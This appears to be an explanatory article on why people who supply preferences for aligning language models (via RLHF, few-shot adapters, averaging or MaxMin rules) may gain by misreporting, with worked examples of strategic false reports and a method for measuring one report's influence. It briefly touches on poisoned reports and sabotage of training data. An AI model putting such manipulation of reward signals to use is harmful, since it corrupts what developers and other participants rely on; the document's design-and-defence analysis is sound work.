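# Incentives to misreport preferences when AI systems adapt to stated group views

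## Who reports, what the model does with it, and what counts as a misreport

Developers increasingly adjust language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to what people say they want. A group might answer a survey, repeatedly pick the better of two replies, or vote on principles, and the developer then changes the model to fit the answers. Researchers call the wider aim pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts with fitting every model to one "Silicon Valley default". Part of the motive is that models reflect the opinions of some demographic groups poorly, even when the prompt explicitly asks for those opinions, as earlier studies described in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found.

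People who supply the answers gain some influence over the model, and a false answer may get them closer to what they want than a true one. A person who would like a slightly more reserved chatbot might ask for a far more reserved one, expecting others to ask for the opposite. Economists have studied the same problem in elections and committees since at least the 1970s. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that it also applies to AI. Once a system's decisions affect more than one person, they argue, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

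A participant is anyone whose stated preferences the system uses. Research papers also call participants labelers, annotators, voters or users. A report is what a participant states, whether a position on a scale, a choice between two answers, or a rating. The adaptation scheme is the whole process that turns reports into the system's behaviour. It includes the questions, the aggregation rule, and the training or prompting that follows. The aggregation rule combines many reports into one target, for instance by averaging them or holding a vote.

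### How reports reach a model

The method that takes the fewest resources leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer writes a person's or group's preferences into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question. The preferences often take the form of a few example questions with preferred answers. Researchers call this method in-context alignment.

Developers can also add a small component alongside the main model. In Group Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, they train a separate network on many groups' answers to predict a new group's preferences from a few context examples. They can then use its predictions to steer the main model. *Reflections and New Directions* lists Group Preference Optimization among the methods that adapt to a group with minimal context.

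Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard method for aligning the leading models. Participants see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The fitting step usually assumes that people choose with some randomness. If a participant values answer A at a and answer B at b, the chance of picking A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), so a participant who values A one point more than B picks A about 73% of the time. In the common version, the developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model to them, even though participants disagree, so the process amounts to an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that the usual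 training objective implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule under which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

Reports can also shape a written document that the developer trains and tests the model against. In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public propose principles on Polis, an online deliberation platform, and vote on one another's proposals. The company merged the results into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. Anthropic's partner in that work, the Collective Intelligence Project, has since built a framework that lets any group write a constitution and shape an open model, as its *Community Models* explains.

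OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise, in which the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to give input on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking, rather than commenting on the Spec itself. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. To turn these disagreements into proposed amendments, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Separately, an automated loop drafted changes and kept those that raised agreement with the participants' rankings. After internal review, the company adopted some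 proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

A participant who wanted to push the Spec in some direction would have had trouble working out how, because staff used their own judgment when deciding how the rankings should change the text. The automated loop was more open to manipulation, because a bloc of false rankings could have changed which proposals survived it. OpenAI's list of limitations includes the small sample, selection bias and the ranker's reading of the Spec, but not insincere rankings. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, has since reorganized the Spec around five values.

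Some public input involves no aggregation rule. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution of its model Claude. The announcement gives no formula for weighing one group against another. Without a formula, people can still overstate their case, but they cannot calculate how doing so will affect the outcome.

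### One model for everyone, for each group, or for each person

The incentive to misreport depends heavily on whom the result affects. When participants share one model, each person's report affects everyone else, so anyone who disagrees with the rest may have a reason to exaggerate. Pooled RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF both train a shared model, though MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the group the model serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) places MaxMin-RLHF alongside methods that build a reward model or an adapted model for each user.

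Giving each group its own model removes the conflict between groups, but members of the same group can still disagree. *Personalized Alignment* warns that group-based methods risk treating a group as homogeneous. This warning applies to incentives too, since members with different preferences compete over a single setting. Membership also starts to matter, because an outsider who can pass as a member gains a say over a model that other people use.

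When each person has their own model, they don't have to compete with others over how it behaves, and misstating their preferences mostly gets them a worse model. But if the developer also uses these personal reports in training that affects everyone's model, some of the incentive to misreport returns.

Real products mix these designs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change, with custom instructions and memory as further layers of the product. Users who dislike a default can often change it for themselves, so they have less reason to fight over defaults than over hard rules.

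### Misreports, mistakes and sabotage

A participant misreports when they report a preference that differs from their true one in order to change what the model does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. Every participant has a true set of values, and an honest participant's choices follow from those values through the probability formula above. A misreporting participant answers as if they held different values, which they picked for their effect on the final model. A single answer can't establish misreporting, because under the formula even an honest participant picks the answer they like less 27% of the time when the gap is one point. The definition therefore concerns a tendency across answers.

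Honest error is common and can look like lying. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their stated preferences; participants missed 91% of the swaps. If people will accept the opposite of their own choice as theirs, a contradiction between two of their reports is weak evidence of bad faith. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. A report cannot be a misreport if the participant has no settled preference for it to contradict. This problem is probably smallest on subjects where people hold firm views, which are also the subjects on which they have most reason to misreport.

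A member who asks for a talkative model in March and a quieter one in June may have changed their mind and told the truth both times. The designer can account for such changes by asking again from time to time. A scheme that punishes inconsistency would penalize members for reporting these changes honestly.

A saboteur misleads the model on purpose but does not care how well it serves them. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate their subject from research on adversarial corruption, in which an attacker manipulates some fraction of the training data. A participant who misreports wants a better model for themselves, so a rule under which lying brings no gain removes the reason to lie. Such a rule does not deter a saboteur, so the developer has to limit the damage from planted data or poisoned reports directly.

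What counts as a truthful report also depends on the role the developer gives the participant. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designer's judgment, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A labeler who is hired to apply the company's standard but sincerely reports a personal taste has done the task wrong without trying to manipulate anything. The definition of a misreport fits best when participants have authority, because the developer then wants to know their own preferences. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each, which would also make clear to participants what counts as an honest answer.

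### Terms from game theory

Preferences are single-peaked when a person has one ideal point on a scale and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point on either side. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) mentions colleagues who must agree on an office temperature. A worker whose ideal is 21 degrees prefers 22 to 24, and 20 to 18.

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a person at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. In a majority vote between two temperatures, voting for the one you prefer is a dominant strategy because your vote either changes nothing or makes that temperature win.

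A rule is strategyproof when reporting the truth is a dominant strategy for every participant. The two-way majority vote passes. Setting the thermostat to the average request fails, since a worker who wants 21 degrees can ask for 25 when the average would otherwise come out at 19. In symbols, write p for a participant's true preference, r for any other report they could make, R for the reports of everyone else, f for the rule and u for the participant's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for them. The rule is strategyproof if, for every participant,

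u(f(p, R)) ≥ u(f(r, R)) for every r and every R.

The requirement is strict. It has to hold even for someone who knows exactly what all the others reported.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which nobody can do better by changing only their own report. If five workers all vote for a temperature that all five dislike, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because no single vote can overturn the result. Because the concept can permit such absurd outcomes, Louis and colleagues use the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no set of participants can all gain by changing their reports together. Equilibrium is a prediction of how people will behave under a rule, while strategyproofness is a property of the rule itself. A rule is group-strategyproof when no set of participants can all gain by misreporting together.

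Theorems limit how many useful rules can be fully strategyproof, so researchers also measure how much participants could gain by misreporting. An and Du describe regret, the most that one participant could gain by changing their report while the others keep theirs. A rule is approximately strategyproof if that gain never exceeds a stated small amount. Designers also want a rule to serve people well. A thermostat that stays at 19 degrees whatever anyone requests is strategyproof, but it may suit nobody. The usual measure of how well a rule serves people is social welfare, the sum or average of the participants' true utilities.

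### Five members and one setting

Suppose five members of a group share one chatbot and have to settle how readily it volunteers opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 it gives its view only when asked, and at 1 it gives its view on everything. The members' ideal points are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. Louis and colleagues use these numbers for an abstract committee, and the chatbot is added here only as an illustration. Three members want a fairly reserved model, two want a forthcoming one, and nobody's ideal lies between 0.25 and 0.65.

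Each member reports one number from 0 to 1, which need not be their ideal point. The aggregation rule turns the five reports into one setting, and the model follows that setting exactly. Preferences are single-peaked, and a member's loss is the distance between the setting and their ideal point, so a setting of 0.25 gives the member whose ideal point is 0.65 a loss of 0.40. Louis and colleagues used the same measure of loss in a laboratory experiment with groups of five, paying each member 100 points minus the distance on a scale from 1 to 100.

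The members also know one another's ideal points. The laboratory subjects knew even more, since they could see the others' votes as they came in and revise their own. Few participants in an AI scheme will know this much, so the example is a better guide to what a misreport could achieve than to how often people would attempt one.

### What the designer has to find out

Before choosing a rule, the designer of an adaptation scheme needs answers to these questions:

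- Who reports? They may be paid labelers, ordinary users, a recruited sample or the members of a group, and it matters whether an outsider could join or one person could report twice.
- What do they want from the model? People who will use it, or whose neighbours will, have a stake in the outcome. A paid labeler who never sees the model again may care only about finishing the task.
- What do they know about the other participants and about the rule? To gain from exaggerating under an average, a participant needs at least a guess at which side of their ideal point the result will fall.
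- How many reports are there, and how far can one of them move the model? One ranking among those of a thousand people carries little weight, whereas a single member of a large group who supplies all the context examples may settle the result alone.

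## Measure how far a few examples move the model

People can gain from misreporting only if it changes the model's behavior, so a designer needs to know how much a single report can change it. This matters most in few-shot adaptation, where a scheme adapts to a new group from a handful of answers, because each answer then represents many others.

### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) showed how to adapt a language model to a group using a few of the group's survey answers, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. For a question with four possible answers, the share of the group that chose each answer, say 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, becomes that answer's preference score. The language model converts the question together with each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. One question thus yields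 four embeddings, each paired with a score.

Next, the developer trains a small transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, separately from the main model. In each round, the training algorithm picks one group at random and splits its questions into context examples and targets. The network receives the scores for the context examples and predicts those for the targets, and the algorithm then adjusts the network to assign the true scores a higher probability. The number of context examples varies between rounds so that the network learns to predict from both short and long contexts. Over many rounds and groups, it learns which answers tend to go together, such as which views on guns accompany which views on climate change.

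The developer adapts the network to a new group by supplying a few of the group's answers as context, and the network predicts the rest without retraining. Those predictions can rank candidate replies from the main model or serve as the reward for training it. The order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions, so a participant gains nothing by answering first.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 US demographic groups, with 500 survey questions, and on 14 countries, with 2,554. They trained the network on some groups and tested it on the others. Each new group supplied 15 context examples when the main model was Alpaca-7B and 20 when it was Llama2-13B-chat. The predictions matched the groups' real answers better than the strongest alternative, by 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. For Nigeria, fewer than ten examples were enough to improve the match.

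Both language models are several generations old, and later comparisons show smaller benefits. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method did about as well as a coin toss on two of three datasets. Those datasets contain simulated individuals choosing between two replies, while the original results concern groups answering surveys. The newer tests therefore don't overturn the older ones, but they suggest that the method transfers poorly to the pairwise choices that most developers collect.

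### What newer methods need

Several methods from 2026 adapt to a new person or preference with about 50 examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one of them, meta reward modelling, in *One Adapts to Any*. Each user's reward model is a weighted sum of two scoring functions that all users share. Training looks for starting weights that predict a person's choices well after one small adjustment based on a few of those choices. For a new user, the method adjusts only the two weights. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, each new user supplied 50 comparisons, and accuracy was just under 70%, between one and two percentage points above a model with no personalization.

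The training procedure also gives extra weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly. This is meant to serve people with unusual tastes, but it also gives people in the training population who answer oddly more influence over the shared starting point than those who answer predictably.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, combine 20 scoring functions, called experts, and train each to specialize in certain kinds of request. To adapt the model, they change only how much each expert counts. With 50 examples of a new preference, such as a taste for humour or for scientific rigour, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%. The same design without the specialization gained 9.57 points. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points, and the benefit levelled off near 100 examples. The first five examples therefore added almost 3 points each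 on average, and the next 45 added about a quarter of a point each. If false examples work as efficiently as true ones, people have the most to gain from lying in their first few answers.

For simulated individual users, the same method gained only 2.47 points, partly because the unadapted model was already right more than 91% of the time. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that studies disagree about whether personalized methods beat ordinary ones. Kang proves that efficient personalization requires the existing users to differ in every respect that could change which reply is best. If everyone in the training data agrees about something, the adapter has little basis for responding to a new group that disagrees, whether the group reports honestly or exaggerates.

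Accuracy figures like these are a poor measure of influence, because a new user's examples might correct many predictions and make nearly as many others wrong, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

### Few people and few questions

A scheme can have few examples because it asks few people or because it asks few questions, and the consequences differ.

If the scheme averages n people's answers to each question on a scale of length L, one person can move the average by at most L/n, by switching their answer from one end of the scale to the other. In the five-member group that shares a chatbot, where the scale runs from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2. With 1,000 people it is 0.001. Asking more questions doesn't change the limit for each one. Group Preference Optimization has a similar limit, because its scores are the shares of a group that chose each option. If 200 members answered a question,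 one of them can shift half a percentage point from one option to another.

The fewer questions people answer, the more the adapter has to infer from each answer. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues' network used 12 of each person's 30 answers to predict the other 18. For the US groups, it had 15 context examples to represent a bank of 500 questions. One false answer in such a small set can alter predictions on dozens of unasked questions. The L/n limit does not apply to those predictions, because the network may respond strongly to a small change in its context.

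Recruiting more people reduces each person's share of the average. Asking more questions doesn't change that share, but it makes the adapter depend less on any one answer.

A group that chooses its own context examples can also steer the model without misreporting, by submitting only its answers to the questions on which its true views are most extreme. The designer can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance or drawing them at random.

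### Why a united group might exaggerate

Disagreement within a group is the familiar reason to exaggerate, but a group whose members agree completely can also gain from it if the adapter is cautious. Some caution makes sense. A few examples may be unrepresentative by chance, so an adapter usually predicts better if it stays fairly close to what groups in general want. A simple cautious adapter sets the model to

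(m·r + c·p) / (m + c)

where r is the group's reported view, m is the number of examples and p is the prior, meaning the setting the adapter would choose with no examples at all. The weight c says how many examples the prior is worth. This formula is only an illustration. Group Preference Optimization contains no such formula, although its training favours predictions close to common answers when the context is short.

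Suppose every member of a group wants a setting of 0.7, the prior is 0.5, and both m and c are 10. If the group reports 0.7, the model ends up at 0.6, so the group has to report 0.9 to get the 0.7 it wants.

More generally, a group whose true view is t does best by reporting t + (c/m)(t − p), provided that number lies on the scale. Its gain over reporting honestly is c·|t − p| / (m + c), which shrinks toward zero as m grows. The table keeps t at 0.7, p at 0.5 and c at 10.

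| Examples (m) | Setting after an honest report | Best report | Setting after the best report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.567 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.90 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.667 | 0.74 | 0.700 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.682 | 0.72 | 0.700 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.002 |

With five examples the group would like to report 1.1, but the scale stops at 1, so even the largest possible exaggeration falls short.

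Exaggeration is also risky for a group that doesn't know how cautious the adapter is. If the group reports 0.9 and the adapter follows reports exactly, the model ends up at 0.9, which is 0.2 from what the members want and twice the error they were trying to avoid. If a designer notices the exaggeration and raises c in response, groups that report honestly get worse results and have a reason to start exaggerating too.

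Giving each group its own faithful model removes the motive to misreport. A faithful model does exactly what the group reports (c = 0 in the formula), so a group that wants 0.7 can report 0.7 and get it. This assumes that the group's members agree and that their reports don't also shape other people's models. If the adapter has to be cautious, the designer can ask the group more questions, or show it the resulting model and let it openly request a correction.

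### When more examples don't help

In some real systems, the pull toward other people's views may not fade as examples accumulate. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores a reply by adding two averages, one of scores inferred from the user's own preferences and one of scores inferred from similar users. The two count equally, however many choices the user has made. Borrowing from similar users reduces noise and helps with new users, but a user who disagrees with those similar users has a lasting reason to overstate the difference. A false report may also change which users the system treats as similar.

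A related effect appears in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026), which studies simulated robots and vehicles. The method finds common directions in which people's preferences vary and weights each one by how well it fits a new user's answers. The formula uses the average fit per answer rather than the total, so no direction ever takes all the weight, and some pull toward a mixture remains even after many answers.

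Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simplified one-layer transformer that learns a person's preferences from pairwise choices. They prove that for some people this adapter's predictions stay wrong even with unlimited examples. The adapter averages the choices, weighted by the features of the answers, and applies one fixed linear rule to the result. But how often someone picks an answer doesn't rise in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. Someone who already picks A 95% of the time can't pick it twice as often when the preference doubles. People whose preferences the adapter keeps getting wrong could still have a reason to misreport them.

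The proof covers only this adapter, though the paper presents the result as a limit of pairwise choices in general. Ordinary logistic regression can recover how strong a preference is from enough varied comparisons, provided people choose with the kind of randomness the paper assumes. The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to decide, which carries information about how strongly they feel. But participants could fake that too, by clicking quickly.

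### Answers with consequences

The survey respondents whose answers trained Group Preference Optimization had no model to influence, unlike a group that knows its answers will shape a chatbot. An and Du assume annotators act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, and note that a deployed system changes the feedback it later receives. Nobody seems to have tested a few-shot adapter on the same questions both when respondents' answers have consequences and when they don't.

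Exaggerated answers would probably also make the adapter mispredict the group's views on questions that weren't in the survey. When people answer honestly, those who give an extreme answer to one question often have strong views on related ones. Suppose a group wants a chatbot that is somewhat more careful about medical questions, and asks for extreme care to overcome the adapter's prior. An adapter trained on honest answers may then predict that the group wants extreme care on legal and financial questions too. The members would get a chatbot that is annoyingly cautious on subjects where they wanted no change. A group that foresees this has some reason not to exaggerate.

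A group that cares more about law than medicine could also exploit the pattern. If it knows that answers about medicine shift the predictions about law, it can misreport its views on medicine to get the predictions it wants on law. Members would need to know a good deal about the adapter, but they could learn it by trial and error if the developer lets them submit new answers and see the effect.

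Retraining on the new reports may not reveal that members are exaggerating. Developers usually test an adapter by hiding some of a group's answers and checking whether it predicts them. If members exaggerate throughout, the hidden answers are also exaggerated, and the adapter can score highly while moving away from what members want. Developers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as whether members change the model's settings after using it for a few weeks.

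### How to measure the influence of one report

A designer can measure influence directly by changing a report and running the adaptation again:

1. Choose the unasked questions that matter most, and record how the model answers them after adapting to the original reports.
2. Repeat the run several times without changing anything. The differences between runs show how much of any later change is noise.
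3. Change one answer by one participant to the opposite end of the scale, rerun the adaptation, and record the change on every unasked question. Do this for each answer in turn.
4. Restore the originals, then change all of one participant's answers together. Several small changes may combine into a large one.
5. Repeat the test with different sets of context examples. *FSPO* (2025), a method for personalizing language models, draws several sets for each simulated user and averages the results. For influence, the largest change matters as well as the average, because an average can hide a set in which one answer decides everything.
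6. For several plausible true preferences, search for the report that brings the model closest to what the participant wants, and compare it with the honest report.

The last step distinguishes how far a participant can move the model from whether they would gain by misreporting. A participant may be able to move the model a long way and still have no reason to misreport, as when the model serves only them and follows their preferences faithfully.

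The cautious formula illustrates what the results might look like. With five members, ten questions, a prior worth ten examples and a scale from 0 to 1, one member changing one answer from 0 to 1 moves the setting by 1/(5 × 20), or 0.01. If that member changes all ten answers, the setting moves by 0.1, and if all five members do so, it moves by 0.5. Without the prior, each figure would double. The prior therefore limits the damage from one false report, but it also gives a united group its reason to exaggerate. A neural network won't follow such simple arithmetic, so the designer has to run the test.

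The closest published test is by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who studied reward models that receive a user's past comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in selected comparisons but didn't change the text. The swap changed only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct. The models did use the examples, since including them raised accuracy on the training data from about 48% to 97% in one case. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, and made little use of which reply the user preferred. Participants would gain little by lying to such a model, because it would personalize little even to honest answers.

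Their own method, P-TTT, adjusts a small part of the model's weights for each user, and the same swap changed 77.81% of its correct predictions. In the simplified network that they analyse, the influence of one answer has an exact formula. Comparison i changes the score gap between two new replies by

a · (dᵢ · d)

where dᵢ is the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, d is the same difference for the two new replies, and a is a constant. Swapping the label reverses the sign, so the gap changes by twice this amount. The effects of separate comparisons add up and the method does not average them, so a user who submits the same comparison twice pushes the model twice as far. A designer who adopts such a method should limit how many comparisons each participant can submit.

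The experiment used simulated users and models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading chatbots, so the percentages may not hold for real users or larger models. It also swapped labels in whole sets of comparisons, so its results apply more to a user who reverses their preferences than to one who slightly changes a single answer. No published test of a few-shot adapter, including Group Preference Optimization, appears to change one answer or one group member and track the effect on unasked questions.

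## Find out who gains under averaging and pairwise comparison

Under each of the most common aggregation rules, somebody can gain by lying about their preferences. A designer can find these lies with a few lines of arithmetic, without running a model.

### Averaging positions

The five members who share a chatbot have ideal points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If the developer sets the model to the average of their reports and everyone is honest, the setting is 0.39, which is too reserved for the member at 0.65. That member can report 1 instead, which raises the setting to 0.46 and cuts their loss from 0.26 to 0.19.

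The other four could gain as well. Each row of the table assumes that only one member lies.

| Ideal point | Best report | New setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Louis and colleagues quote Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives voting power "to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". That is a fair description of averaging when people report honestly. But when people exaggerate, moderates gain most, because members with extreme views have little room left on the scale to exaggerate.

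Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give a formula for the best report. If n people count equally, a person with ideal point b should report

n·b − T

where T is the total of everyone else's reports. If the answer falls off the scale, the best report is the nearest end. The same formula can be written as b + (n − 1)(b − m), where m is the average of the others' reports, so the best lie multiplies a person's disagreement with the others by n − 1 and adds it to their true view. In a group of five, that means adding four times the disagreement. In a group of 1,000 it means adding 999 times the disagreement, which sends almost everyone to an end of the scale, even though doing so moves the setting by no more than 0.001.

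A liar therefore needs to know only the total of the others' reports, and a rough guess is usually enough. The member at 0.65 gains by reporting 1 as long as the other four reports average less than about 0.61. Above that, the lie moves the result too far, and an honest report would have served the member better.

### When everyone exaggerates

If all five members follow the formula, they report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the setting is 0.40. These reports form a Nash equilibrium. Renault and Trannoy show that averaging always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same setting. Everyone whose ideal point is above that setting reports 1, everyone below it reports 0, and only a person whose ideal point equals it may report something in between. Every such equilibrium is also a strong Nash equilibrium, so no group can coordinate its reports in a way that benefits all its members.

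The equilibrium setting is the median of the n ideal points and the n − 1 fractions 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. For the five members, the nine numbers in order are 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.85, and the middle one is 0.4.

In this group the exaggerations almost cancel, and the setting moves by only 0.01. In other groups it can move much further. Suppose two members want 0 and three want 0.6. Honest reports average 0.36. If the three report 1, the setting rises to the 0.6 they want, and the other two can't lower it because they are already reporting 0. Renault and Trannoy calculate that in a large population with a true average of 0.5, the equilibrium can fall anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.71.

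Even where the setting hardly moves, the reports lose most of their information. From reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, a developer can learn only that three members want less than 0.40 and two want more. A group with ideal points of 0.35, 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.45 would send the same reports, although its members nearly agree. A developer who took the reports at face value would see a sharp split in both groups and could not tell which members the compromise hurts.

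A French training tax, worth about €2 billion in 2011, worked in a similar way. Firms had to pay it but could choose which schools and programmes received their share, so the overall allocation was an average of their choices, weighted by how much each paid. Renault and Trannoy note that firms, especially small ones, typically gave everything to one institution although they could split the money. That fits the theory, but a small firm might also pick one school to save paperwork. Laboratory subjects exaggerate under averaging too, though only mildly in one experiment that Renault and Trannoy cite.

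### Adding up rewards

In many AI schemes, the developer estimates how much each participant values various features of a reply, instead of asking for a position on a single scale. The developer then adds up the estimates and trains the model to produce the replies with the highest total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a two-person example to show how to manipulate such a rule. Their example is abstract, so here the two features are detail and warmth, and the participants are Ana and Ben. Ana cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares only about warmth, so his are (0, 1). The model can give a balanced reply with features (1/2, 1/2) or a thorough but cold one with features (3/4, 0). A person's value for a reply is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching feature.

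| | Balanced reply | Cold reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ana's value if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ana lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Honest reports produce the balanced reply, which is worth 1/2 to Ana. If she pretends to dislike warmth when she is actually indifferent to it, the cold reply wins and she gets 3/4. Ben then gets nothing, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

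The lie works because Ana's false weight on warmth cancels Ben's. Adding (1, −1) to (0, 1) gives (1, 0), so the developer maximizes Ana's true preferences alone. Ana needs to know the total of the other participants' weights, just as a liar under averaging needs to know the total of their positions, but she doesn't need to know which replies the model can give. For these replies, a rough idea of the total is enough, since any reported weight on warmth below −0.5 changes the result.

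Ana lies through her choices between pairs of replies. If two replies were equally detailed but one was a full point warmer, an honest Ana would pick each half the time. To lie, she picks the warmer one about 27% of the time. From her answers alone, the developer can't tell her apart from someone who really finds warm chatbots irritating.

The designer might try to stop Ana by limiting how strong a report can be, for instance by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. She can get around the limit by reporting (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 like the honest reports. The balanced reply then totals 0.4 and the cold one 0.45. Ben may also retaliate. If he pretends to dislike detail and reports (−1, 1) while Ana reports (1, −1), the weights cancel, so both replies total zero and the developer has no basis for choosing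 between them.

### One liar among a hundred honest people

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can destroy nearly all the social welfare that summing rewards would otherwise achieve. Their proof uses a case with three features and two options.

Suppose 100 of 101 participants care slightly about the first feature, with a weight of 0.01 each. The last participant cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the third. Option A scores 0.9999 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Option B scores 0 on the first, 0.01 on the second and 0.99995 on the third.

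With honest reports, A wins by 0.9999 to 0.01. The last participant gets nothing from A, so they claim to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. This raises B's reported total to 0.99995, just enough to win. The participants' true total falls from almost 1 to 0.01. Making B's score on the second feature even smaller, and adjusting the other scores to match, can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

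This worst case is unlikely in practice for two reasons. First, the welfare that survives equals the liar's gain, so the more welfare the lie destroys, the weaker the motive for it. Here the liar destroys 0.99 of value to gain 0.01, and even a slight dislike of lying would probably stop them. Second, the hundred others must care so little that their combined weight is no more than one person's maximum report. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, A would win by about 100 to 1. But rescaling treats people who barely care as if they cared a great deal, and it doesn't stop Ana.

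The theorem does establish that good performance with honest participants guarantees nothing once a single participant lies. However, the liar must know which two options are in contention, a feature that separates them and that others ignore, and roughly how strong the others' combined support is. Switching to a strategyproof rule doesn't easily solve the problem, since any such rule can also greatly reduce welfare in the worst case.

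### Serving the worst-off first

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same false report defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which gives priority to whoever the model serves worst. This method might seem harder to exploit because the strength of a satisfied person's preferences shouldn't matter. Their analysis leaves out the penalty that the method applies when the model moves away from its original behaviour.

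Suppose Ben instead values detail and warmth equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2), while Ana and the two replies stay the same. The balanced reply is worth 0.5 to each of them. The cold reply is worth 0.75 to Ana and 0.375 to Ben. A rule that maximizes the lowest value selects the balanced reply, because its lowest value is 0.5 rather than 0.375. Ana again reports (1, −1), which makes the balanced reply appear worthless to her. The lowest reported value is now 0 for the balanced reply and 0.375 for the cold one, so the rule selects the cold reply. Although the rule is meant to protect the worst-off person, Ana's misreport raises her true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's from 0.5 to 0.375.

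Adding participants protects a minimum less than it protects a sum. To change a sum, a liar has to outweigh everyone else's support for the option they oppose, whereas to change a minimum they only have to appear worse off under that option than anyone appears under the one they want. Adding contented participants doesn't make that harder. Ana only needs to know how badly the unhappiest person would fare with the cold reply. In the example, any reported weight on warmth below −0.25 is enough to change the result.

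When the rule compares groups rather than individuals, one person who lies has to shift the estimate for a whole group, so the smallest groups are probably the easiest to exploit. The designer could also check claims of misery against other evidence, such as whether the people who make them stop using the model.

### Pairwise comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores in standard, pooled RLHF rank replies by Borda count if data is unlimited and pairs are drawn uniformly at random.

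The reason lies in how the developer fits the scores. Write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons in which people picked a over b, and s for the score. Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the best fit satisfies, for every reply a,

sum over b of p(a, b) = sum over b of exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b)))

The left side measures how often reply a won, and the right side measures how often the scores predict it will win. The right side rises with s(a), so a reply that won more often must have a higher score, whichever replies it beat. A liar can exploit this because a win over a terrible reply counts as much as a win over the closest rival.

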